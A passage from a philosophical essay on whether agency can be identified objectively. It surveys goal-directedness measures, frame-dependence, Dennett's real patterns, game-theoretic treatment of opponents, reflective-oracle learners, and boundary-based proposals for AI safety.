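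A system's exact goal is also hard to identify. MacDermott and colleagues studied the best routes across a grid to goal regions of different sizes. As they widened the region from one square to three, the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. When their program searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed above 32. The best route always led to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal explained it better. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the goal was the whole region or only its nearest squares.

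Rajcic and Søgaard think this problem is general. A tennis player who wins by a wide margin may have wanted only to win, and a mouse that takes cheese may want to eat it now or to keep it for later. We can test some of these questions by experiment, for example by offering the mouse cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow, but there are always finer distinctions to test.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures usually consider one agent in a world that doesn't respond to it. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one moves away from it. That mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To find out, the second mouse has to work out how the first reasons, including how the first thinks the second reasons. The calculations quickly become too long to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. But a measure may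 be objective even if it is hard to compute.

The score also depends on which variables we choose. Any system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score if the goal can be a function of its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes. They suggest treating the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, since a low score may only mean that we have chosen the wrong variables.

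### Looking inside

Because behaviour leaves so much undecided, some tests also examine the internal states that produce it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states could represent beliefs about things it can't observe, and whether it acts in the best way given those beliefs and a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests behaviour by making controlled changes to an agent's surroundings, and also examines the agent's internal representations.

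Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can mislead us because luck and circumstances affect it. For example, the best poker player may lose with bad cards. Kagan and colleagues divide systems into three classes. Systems in the first react directly to their inputs, like a simple reflex. Systems in the second have some memory or transform their inputs in a more complicated way, but always by the same rule. In the third, what the system has done changes the rule. They think only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are.

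This condition and the two main tests of behaviour disagree about some familiar cases:

| | Does a goal predict it better than a mechanism does? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does its own rule change with experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | borderline | no | no |
| Go program that has stopped learning | yes | probably not | no |
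| Neighbour | yes | yes | yes |

The Go program steers games towards victory better than almost any person, and an opponent who ignored its goal would soon lose. But if someone changed the rules, it would go on playing to win by the old ones. Whether it is an agent depends on whether we care more about what it achieves or about how it would cope with change.

Looking inside a system still requires assumptions. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, researchers who search a network for signs of goals train their tools on systems they already consider goal-directed. Someone who doubts that those systems have goals would have no reason to trust the tools. The person at the door also can't use this method, because they can't look inside the neighbour.

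These results strengthen the case for the weak reading of step 2 of the agent-free argument. Even someone who knew how the neighbour would respond to everything could describe the neighbour as a mechanism. The strong reading is still false for anyone who gives contrived explanations little weight from the start. If the person rehangs the door and the push becomes a pull, a motor that can only push is ruled out and the wind is a poor explanation. To reach that conclusion, the person has to choose which variables to consider and which explanations to take seriously. Supporters of the agent-free view can't object to such choices in principle, because they make similar ones when they divide the world into an inside and an outside and list the options on each side.

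## Whether agency depends on a choice of description

All the tests for agency so far depend on prior choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test could avoid this. They call the full set of choices a reference frame, and claim that whether a system is an agent always depends on the frame.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues take their definition largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. A thermostat can meet or fail these conditions depending on how we describe it.

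Someone has to decide whether the thermostat is just the box on the wall or also includes the heater. Niels Bohr gave the similar example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice can change the results of a calculation. Suppose a program plays a video game, and a preliminary step shrinks each picture before the program's neural network processes it. The shrinking could count as part of the program or part of its environment. Two of the original pictures, A and B, come up equally often and look identical once shrunk. The program has only one possible move, which earns 1 point after A and nothing after B.

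Researchers in reinforcement learning give each situation a value, which is the score the learner can expect from it. If the shrinking belongs to the program, the program meets two situations, with values of 1 and 0. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, it meets only one, with a value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0.5.$$

Jiang lists other quantities that depend on the boundary, including which policy is best. A standard theorem about the program's performance guarantees an average of at least 0.5 points if the shrinking belongs to the environment, but only −0.5 if it belongs to the program, which is useless because no score can be below zero. However, the program's actual average is 0.5 points in both cases. We can measure it by letting the program play and counting the points, without deciding where the program ends. Jiang also proves guarantees that don't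 depend on the boundary.

The second condition is that a system must be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so the wall isn't the source of its fall, even though we could describe falling over as something it does. A bird flapping its wings does seem to be the source of its own movement. We need a causal model to draw this distinction, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure for finding agents depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of a house includes the temperature and the heater but not the thermostat, the cold appears to turn the heater on.

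The formal tests showed that any behaviour fits some goal, so the third condition depends on how we pick out the meaningful goals. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of always setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour we count. A working thermostat does something different when the room gets cold, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it doesn't, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature.

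Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work. The argument shows that we have to make choices. They also call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim, since there may be good reasons to prefer one frame to another. They themselves suggest that we might choose frames for their predictive power.

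Even if agency depends on the frame, the verdict on some systems may be the same in every frame. A system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, so if a stone has no meaningful goal in any sensible frame, it isn't an agent in any of them, whether or not it meets the other three conditions.

### Relative and subjective

In a reply, Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not objective. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the platform. Anyone can measure either speed, and neither depends on opinion.

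*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives a definition of agency that depends on choices about what counts as outside the system, which of its states to group together, and how far ahead to look. The paper denies that this is an "arbitrary observer effect", and compares two systems only when these choices are the same for both.

In the speed analogy, a physicist can convert a speed from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 30, and some facts are the same in both frames, such as whether the passenger bumps into someone. Abel and colleagues give no comparable rule for converting verdicts about agency, and don't discuss which verdicts stay the same across frames.

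We can look for some that do. Suppose we accept two standards for having a goal: the goal must predict the system's behaviour either about as well as a mechanical description does, or better. Suppose we also accept two standards for adapting: the system must either respond to its inputs or change its own rule with experience. With the boundary in the usual place, these give four frames:

| Standard for a goal | Standard for adapting | Stone | Thermostat | Neighbour |
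|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicts about as well | responds to inputs | no | yes | yes |
| predicts about as well | changes its rule | no | no | yes |
| predicts better | responds to inputs | no | no | yes |
| predicts better | changes its rule | no | no | yes |

Of the three verdicts, only the one on the thermostat has depended on the choice of frame so far. But if we allowed any frame at all, we could choose one in which a single fixed rule covers everything the neighbour does, as with the mouse and the cheese. The neighbour then wouldn't count as adapting, and that verdict would change too. So we can claim only that the neighbour is an agent in every reasonable frame, and we have to explain what makes a frame reasonable.

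Some disagreements between frames are only about the word "agent". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes four levels of agency and points out that philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually mean the highest. Two people who have different levels in mind can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent even if they agree on how it works.

Other disagreements arise because one description leaves something out. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that processes information and models its surroundings for use in later interactions. Their definition is broader than Giulio Tononi's, which requires some degree of consciousness, and narrower than Carlo Rovelli's, which includes anything that interacts. They think only a system with parts can organise information. An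 atom could therefore be an agent if we regard it as made of particles, but not if our theory treats it as a single thing. Similarly, either the ants or the anthill can be agents, depending on the scale at which we describe them.

Barzegar and colleagues conclude that agency is a matter of perspective, but their examples don't require this. The ants and the anthill are different systems, so both can be agents. The two descriptions of the atom differ because one omits its parts. If those parts did organise information, a theory that ignored them would be incomplete. Choosing between the carriage and the platform as a frame of reference is different, because a passenger who uses the carriage hasn't overlooked anything.

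### An alternative based on information processing

Kagan and colleagues want a condition that depends only on the system. As the section on formal tests explained, they think that a system can be an agent only if what it has done changes the rule by which it responds. They write this as

$$T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t),$$

where *Tₜ* is the system's rule at time *t*, *Rₜ* is its response, and *G* determines how the response changes the rule.

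But we have to choose what counts as a system's rule and what counts as its memory. Imagine a doorbell that rings half as loudly with each press, at volumes of 8, 4 and 2. We can say that its rule changes from "ring at 8" to "ring at 4". We can also say that its rule is always "ring at the stored volume, then halve it" and only the stored number changes. The first description puts the bell in Kagan and colleagues' highest class, and the second puts it in the class below, which has memory but a fixed rule. The same is true of any system that fits their equation, because *G* never changes and we can count *Tₜ* as part of the system's memory.

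Kagan and colleagues' own examples raise this problem. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. They put it in the middle class because its resistance changes but the equations that govern it don't. They then add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity and put the result in the highest class, although fixed equations govern the adjustments too. Thermostats are also hard to place. They list ordinary on/off thermostats in the lowest class but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the middle one.

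The two memristors differ measurably. In simulations with a regularly repeating input, the plain one's response settled into a repeating loop, while the adjustable one's loop kept drifting. Anyone who ran the same test for the same length of time would find this. It is a fact about the devices, but we have to choose whether to call it a changing rule or a slow memory. The paper's condition is therefore objective in much the same way as speed is, and it still depends on a reference frame.

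*A Matter of Time* (2026) also bases agency on how a system works. It starts from how organisms keep rebuilding the structures that hold them together, and defines agency as an organism's ability to anticipate events and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. Because these structures decay and recover at different speeds, anyone who applies the theory has to specify the time scales.

### Patterns that are there to find

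If we can't do without frames, we need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test, which is whether they help us predict things. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can touch a centre of gravity, but an engineer can use one to predict whether a lorry will tip over. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but doesn't help predict anything.

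Dennett also discusses gliders in the Game of Life. To record a grid of 100 by 100 cells one cell at a time takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains nothing but a glider, we only need to record which of 10,000 positions and which of 16 forms the glider has, and this takes

$$\log_2(10{,}000 \times 16) \approx 17.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can also use the same few bits to predict where it will be later. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it lets us describe or predict something with fewer bits. The number of bits people could save by noticing the glider doesn't depend on whether they notice it.

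By this standard, the neighbour's goal of getting in is a real pattern, because it shortens the description of many different movements. The rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock does not shorten the description of the rock's behaviour. We could then call a frame reasonable if it lets us describe or predict a system more briefly than we could without it.

Engel (1995) objects in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how beliefs and goals relate to the physical facts. Thermostats show that the notion may be too weak, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is also a brief and accurate summary. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter rule that we should speak of beliefs and goals only when they unify events that otherwise have little in common. The neighbour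 pushes at the door, tries the back window and phones a locksmith. These actions have little in common except their goal. A thermostat does the same thing by the same mechanism every time, so mentioning a goal adds nothing to the mechanical description. This rule gives a reason to reject the one frame in the table that counts the thermostat as an agent.

### Whether useful descriptions depend on the observer

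A pattern that saves bits for one observer may be useless to another. John Wentworth's "natural abstraction hypothesis" is that many different kinds of mind will nevertheless converge on the same summaries of the world, such as the pressure of a gas. Martín Soto objected that pressure would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particle. Wentworth replied that the particle moves chaotically, so without extremely precise measurements nobody could predict its later position any better than from the pressure, temperature and volume.

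Soto pointed out that useful summaries then depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed. They also agreed that this might matter little in practice, because capable observers can learn new concepts and build new instruments. Soto thought agency was similar, in that observers with different senses and goals may find it useful to treat different things as agents. But he thought experienced observers might still come to agree, because physics and mathematics limit which descriptions work.

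*Abstractions are not Natural* supports the objection with a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both must use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top" and "bottom", and the second "edge" and "middle", although they see the same grid.

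Wentworth replied that the hypothesis applies to observers with fairly general abilities. Limited observers may use only some of the natural concepts, and an observer with enormous computing power could do without them by calculating everything in detail. But correct reasoning that uses little computation will rely on them.

Another commenter imagined both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first player would also need to learn "edge" and "middle". If this is right, people who live among neighbours have a reason to develop the concept of an agent whatever else they care about, though someone who dealt only with wind might not have that reason.

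### Hypotheses without an observer

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to state hypotheses about the world without giving any observer a special place in them. They start from a problem with AIXI, whose hypotheses are all about its own inputs. To use a theory of physics, AIXI needs a "bridge rule" that translates the state of the universe into inputs such as the pixels of its camera.

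As a result, AIXI would take fairly seriously the odd hypothesis that the laws of physics will change if every pixel goes black, because it is short when stated in terms of pixels. Kosoy and Appel note that covering the camera with a towel should not change the laws of physics. The hypothesis would be very long if stated in terms of atoms, because a camera is a complicated object.

Their hypotheses instead jointly describe the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. A procedure called the bridge transform works out from such a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with the calculation 7 × 9. Suppose a reasoner hasn't done the calculation and thinks the answer might be 63 or 42. If nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, both answers are compatible with the physical facts, and the universe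 isn't running the calculation. If someone types the calculation into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so only one answer is compatible with the physical facts, and the universe is running the calculation.

The reasoner locates itself the same way, by asking where the universe runs the reasoner's own program. That program may run nowhere, in one place or in several. The hypothesis does not single out any of these places.

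The reasoner in this method can't describe its uncertainty with a single probability distribution, because the bridge transform would then imply that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, in which the reasoner works with a set of distributions and prepares for the worst one. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy explained that they developed it for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. A reasoner inside the universe, like Emmy, is always in this position.

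The original theory also restricted what a reasoner could prefer. Roughly, the reasoner had to prefer that the universe run more programs, so the destruction of everything was always the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel found this strange, since people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the bridge transform to remove the restriction.

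This work suggests that hypotheses about the world don't need to give any perspective a special place in the model. But to compare policies, the theory has to refer to the program of whoever is choosing, so it still needs an agent at that stage. Supporters of membranes can't claim the theory either, because its basic terms don't include a boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy and Appel object to that boundary partly because it isn't a clearly defined property of the physical universe.

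### The same objection to boundaries

This is a serious difficulty for the agent-free view, because the first of Abel and colleagues' four claims is that identifying a boundary requires a frame. If a foundation must leave out agents because we need a frame to identify them, it must leave out boundaries for the same reason. To calculate infiltration, Critch has to choose the variables, the length of a time step and a way to combine the steps. Even whether an event is random can depend on the boundary. Jiang points out that if a learner's inputs include the whole memory of the computer running a game, with its random-number generator, then nothing in the game is random.

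The best reply is that boundaries need fewer choices. On Abel and colleagues' account, every frame for agency includes a boundary and three further choices. Suppose that two people agree on each choice nine times in ten, and that the choices are independent. They will agree about the boundary 90 per cent of the time, but about all four choices only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. This is a good reason to define boundaries first and agents later. It is an argument from economy, though, and doesn't show that we know about boundaries and don't know about agents. It also makes the gap look larger than it is, because a theory of control needs more than a boundary. Someone has to list the options on each side, and people can disagree about those too.

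Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three conditions, and a defender could also use this point. Choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about, without yet claiming anything about that system. A theory could then allow every possible boundary and favour none. But "there is a boundary here" would be true everywhere, and the theory would still need a measure such as infiltration to pick out the boundaries that matter. Someone who wanted to keep agents in their theory could be just as permissive and use "is an agent relative to this frame" as a basic term.

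The number of choices matters less than how often they change the answer. We can say the neighbour ends at the skin, at the coat or at the tip of a walking stick, and the neighbour is an agent in every case, so we can be surer that there is an agent in the hallway than where it ends. Everyone can see the edge of the thermostat's box, but people still argue about whether the thermostat is an agent. A gust of wind has no clear edge, but hardly anyone would call it an agent, wherever we drew the edge.

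## Treating other agents as events or as players

A theory without agents might predict the neighbour's pushing as well as one with them. A 1982 dispute in the journal *Management Science* raised much the same issue about opponents in games.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. A player can then assign probabilities to an opponent's next move, just as to tomorrow's weather. The player predicts the move from all the available information and chooses the best response. To Kadane and Larkey, this made some of game theory's usual distinctions seem unimportant, such as the one between two-player games and games with more players. Whether a game is played once or many times seemed to them to matter more than it does in conventional game theory.

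Game theorists usually look for "solution concepts", which describe how players would act if they were rational and expected each other to be rational. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey rejected such concepts as a guide to what a player should do. Harsanyi (1982) objected in a comment on the paper that this amounts to "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about players who aren't fully rational.

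Kadane and Larkey's player could use this information too, because the player's probabilities can reflect it. But then the player has to think about what the opponent wants and expects, which people don't do when they forecast the weather. *Management Science* later printed several notes on the exchange, and *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* describes the two approaches as "virtually first cousins" that still have substantive differences.

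### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Suppose that one of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the other coin comes from a source that shows heads 70 per cent of the time, the matcher should always play heads, and will earn an average of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

a round. Against an opponent who notices this and always plays tails, the same strategy earns −1 a round.

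If the matcher plays heads with probability *p* and the opponent knows *p*, the opponent will choose whichever side the matcher is less likely to play. The matcher's average payoff is then −|2*p* − 1|, which is highest when *p* is one half. This is the equilibrium strategy, and it earns 0 against any opponent, including the 70 per cent source. A matcher who treats that source as a rational opponent therefore gives up 0.4 a round. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about rock, paper, scissors, where someone whose opponent has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper instead of picking at random.

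The matcher may not know which kind of opponent they have. If *q* is the probability that the opponent will anticipate them, always playing heads earns

$$0.4(1-q) - q = 0.4 - 1.4q,$$

which is better than tossing a coin as long as *q* is below about 0.29. The matcher can also learn from the results. Three losses in a row are about 37 times as likely against an opponent who anticipates heads as against the source, so they would raise *q* from 0.1 to about 0.8. All of this is ordinary probability, as Kadane and Larkey would want, but it works only because one of the matcher's hypotheses is about an opponent who responds to them.

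Counting the opponent's moves isn't enough. Suppose the matcher always plays whichever side the opponent has shown more often, and plays heads when they are tied. An opponent who works this out can play tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, and win every round. The matcher will have seen about as many heads as tails, so it will expect to break even while losing 1 each round.

### What the word "agent" saves

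A defender of the agent-free view can reply that the matcher's model was too simple. Many processes depend on what we have done to them, as when a path wears away where we walk. The matcher could keep a table of what the other side does after each possible sequence of recent moves, without ever calling the other side an agent.

Such a table would need 64 predictions, one for each possible history of the last three rounds, because each round has four possible results (4³ = 64). "It wants to mismatch me" is much shorter. It also carries over to new games. If the players switch to rock, paper, scissors, the table is useless, but someone who knows the rules and thinks the opponent wants to win can make predictions from the first round.

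The shorter description has a cost of its own, because it predicts nothing without a method for working out which move would serve a goal. Suppose that this method takes 500 bits to describe, that each game's goal takes another 5, and that each game would otherwise need a new table of 64 bits. After *n* games, the two descriptions have lengths of

$$500 + 5n \quad \text{and} \quad 64n \text{ bits}.$$

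The goal-based description is longer for the first eight games and shorter from the ninth onwards. With these figures, the concept of an agent isn't worth having for a single game of matching pennies, but it would be for the thousands of different situations in which people deal with one another.

The concept of an agent therefore meets the standard that Dennett set for the intentional stance. Without it, we would have to relearn each opponent in each new game. But avoiding that work doesn't show that "agent" must be a basic term. A theory can introduce the term later, by defining an agent as anything that a goal and a planning method describe more briefly than a table does.

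"It wants to mismatch me" is also incomplete, because the opponent's move depends on what it expects the matcher to play. Adversarial risk analysis, a method for planning against attackers, accounts for such expectations. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), its users treat an adversary's behaviour like any other random quantity, but derive the probabilities from their beliefs about what the adversary wants and believes. The method therefore assigns probabilities to the adversary's moves, as Kadane and Larkey proposed, while still using the information that Harsanyi wanted to keep.

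*Insider threat modeling* (2019) argues that conventional risk analysis can't represent an intelligent adversary's strategic thinking, and that the standard game-theoretic method unrealistically requires every player's starting beliefs to be common knowledge. In a game where *n* players move at once, the game-theoretic method also requires *n*(*n* − 1) probability distributions to describe those beliefs, while adversarial risk analysis requires only *n* − 1. With five players, the game-theoretic method requires 20 distributions and adversarial risk analysis requires 4.

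### Opponents with and without beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, use one theory to compare the two ways of treating other agents. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a decision-maker who can't see the state of the world directly. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. A POMDP can represent another agent's actions only as noise, meaning a fixed chance that the world will change by itself.

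In an interactive POMDP, the decision-maker also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent. Some of these models are "subintentional": they predict the agent's actions without giving it beliefs or goals, as the matcher did by counting heads and tails. "Intentional" models give the agent beliefs and preferences and assume that it acts rationally on them. The decision-maker can consider both kinds at once and update the probability of each model as evidence comes in.

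Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can observe or change the other's model directly. Each can affect what the other believes only by changing something in the environment that the other can observe. They call this assumption autonomy. It closely resembles the idea that we deal with others only through a boundary, but their theory includes agents as well as the boundary.

Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10 and opening the tiger's door −100. Listening for a growl instead has a payoff of −1, and the growl comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. A second player faces the same doors, and whenever either player opens one, the tiger's position is reset at random.

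Suppose that the first player hears two growls from the left. If nobody opened a door in between, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 on average. If the second player did open a door, the first growl is out of date. The probability is then only 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5.

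The first player therefore needs to know how likely the second player was to open a door. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise model, that chance is 0.2 on every turn. With an intentional model, the first player can work out what the second has probably heard and how many turns are left. In a three-turn game, its estimate for the second turn is then about 0.034. If we ignore the doors' occasional creaks, opening the right-hand door after two growls is worth about 4.8 with the noise model and 6.4 with the intentional one.

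In a game of one turn, the two models make the same prediction and do equally well, which fits Kadane and Larkey's view that repetition matters. A player with one turn left should open a door only if they are at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other. If all the beliefs the second player could hold are equally likely, they will be that sure about each door a tenth of the time, so they will open one of the doors with probability 0.2. The noise model is accurate here because it uses the same figure as this calculation about a rational agent. Someone could also have found the figure by watching many such games, but it would have been wrong for the later turns of longer ones.

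The second player may have beliefs about the first, including beliefs about what the first believes about the second. Nobody can compute the best action exactly if these nested beliefs continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop them at a chosen level. A player at level 0 treats others as noise, a player at level 1 can model others as level-0 players, and so on. With ten models at each level, a player at level 3 has to solve about a thousand POMDPs and can still misjudge an opponent at level 4. At any chosen level, the calculation ends with models that treat other agents as noise or simple mechanisms.

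### When a learner meets its equals

AIXI, the ideal learner from the first section, doesn't need levels. Any opponent is just part of one of the programs that AIXI considers as possible environments. This is about as close as a formal theory of learning comes to treating other agents as events.

A learner of this kind will eventually predict its environment correctly if it gives the true environment some probability from the start. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth". They showed that if players in an endlessly repeated game all have a grain of truth about one another, and each responds optimally to their beliefs, they will eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

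AIXI doesn't meet this condition when it faces another AIXI. All its hypotheses are computable in a certain sense, but AIXI isn't, so none of them describes an environment that contains another AIXI. This is an example of the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which strategies in the class the other players are using.

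Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best response is always another strategy of the same kind, so this class of strategies contains a grain of truth. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class. We could add that response too, but then the other player would have a new strategy to expect, which could change their own best response.

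Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself uses the oracle. One could try to defeat the oracle with a program that uses it to check whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite. If the program's probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to report this, and the program would output 0. If it were below one half, the program would output 1. The only consistent probability is one half, in which case the oracle may answer at random. This is also the solution to matching pennies, which the program is in effect playing against a forecast of itself.

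When all programs can use the same oracle, the resulting class of strategies includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Each player's beliefs about the others can then contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the others' actual strategies a nonzero probability.

This isn't always enough if the players don't know the rules. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the opponent always plays heads. The matcher could win every round by playing only heads, and the opponent could by learning the pattern and playing the opposite. But each began almost certain that changing its habit would end its rewards forever, so neither experiments. Leike and colleagues prove that players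 avoid such traps if they use Thompson sampling, in which they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and act for a while as if it were true.

Wyeth and colleagues give fuller proofs and point out that these players need not know at first that they have opponents. The players' hypotheses describe whole environments and don't have to separate an opponent from the rest. Even so, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best response tends to 1. This strongly supports the agent-free view, because a learner can come to play well against agents without having a separate category for them.

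The support has limits. The theorem covers the long run, and a person who has to choose heads or tails now can't search through every program. A computer could approximate a suitable oracle as closely as we like, but nobody could tell when the approximation had become good enough. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle, except perhaps in special cases such as members of a common culture. And although the learner doesn't need the concept of an agent, the class works only because its designers used that concept to make sure it contained rational opponents.

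### Learners that include themselves

AIXI's hypotheses cover everything except its own choices. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace these hypotheses with ones about "universes", each of which generates both the learner's actions and its observations. A similar learner studied by Wyeth and Hutter fails partly because its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues include that behaviour in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a related device of their own.

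A learner of this kind can treat what it does as evidence about what others will do. Suppose it plays a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the learner regards the opponent's choice as an independent event, defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the probability that the opponent cooperates. But if it thinks that the opponent will make the same choice as itself with probability *s*, then

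$$\text{cooperating is worth } 3s, \qquad \text{defecting is worth } s + 4(1-s) = 4 - 3s,$$

and cooperating is better whenever *s* is above two thirds. Against an exact copy of itself, *s* is 1.

Many decision theorists would object that cooperating doesn't cause an opponent to cooperate, just as pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm. Meulemans and colleagues answer that someone who pushes the needle interferes from outside the system, whereas this learner's choice is part of the universe it is predicting. The learner would predict less accurately if it ignored the link between its own choice and its copy's. This supports the prediction, but a critic can accept it and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

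The learner gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, so it has a reason to expect others to resemble it. If one player's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated players take about 2,000, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000 because the description can use the same program twice. Meulemans and colleagues summarise the rule as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". It resembles Mill's argument from analogy, but starts from the learner's behaviour rather than its feelings.

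This saving comes from similarity and would be just as large for two identical thermostats. A learner could therefore predict its copy accurately without classifying either of them as an agent. The learner couldn't reuse its own program to predict an opponent built quite differently, such as a company or a cat, and a description of what the opponent wants would save more.

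## Harm, consent and respect when agency is uncertain

Someone who can predict the neighbour well still has to decide what they may do to the neighbour. They might bolt the door, brick it up or ask the neighbour to wait. Most of the people who brought boundaries into AI safety cared about such decisions. They hoped boundaries would let them state moral rules without first settling what others are or want.

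### Protecting boundaries instead of preferences

*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) gives three examples of things that stay safe by controlling what gets in. A bacterium keeps out toxins, a nation defends its borders, and a person filters the information that reaches their mind. We can respect a bacterium's membrane without knowing what the bacterium prefers, or whether it prefers anything. This is attractive because preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

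The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) wanted to use boundaries in his Open Agency Architecture, a 2022 plan for using powerful AI systems safely. According to *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, he hoped they could provide a minimal morality for the first such systems. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces a 2023 comment in which he gives his favourite rule as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought this far less ambitious than giving a machine human values.

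According to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad wanted precise rules against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He borrowed this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who separates concern, respect and cooperation.

The 2023 rule refers to sentient beings rather than agents, so someone still has to decide which things are sentient. davidad mainly had humans in mind, and he expected people to help build the AI system's picture of what the world contains. He thought the system might start from a neutral description of causes and identify things with boundaries in a further layer, which is close to the agent-free view. But in this plan people specify whom the system should protect, and boundaries are used only to define what it should protect them from.

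davidad accepted that such rules would cover only part of safety. In a passage that *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes, he expected them to work against violence and pandemics but probably not against cancer, which grows inside the boundary. The post itself objects that no finite list of rules would be enough, and that a machine that merely followed one could still leave humanity in a dystopia.

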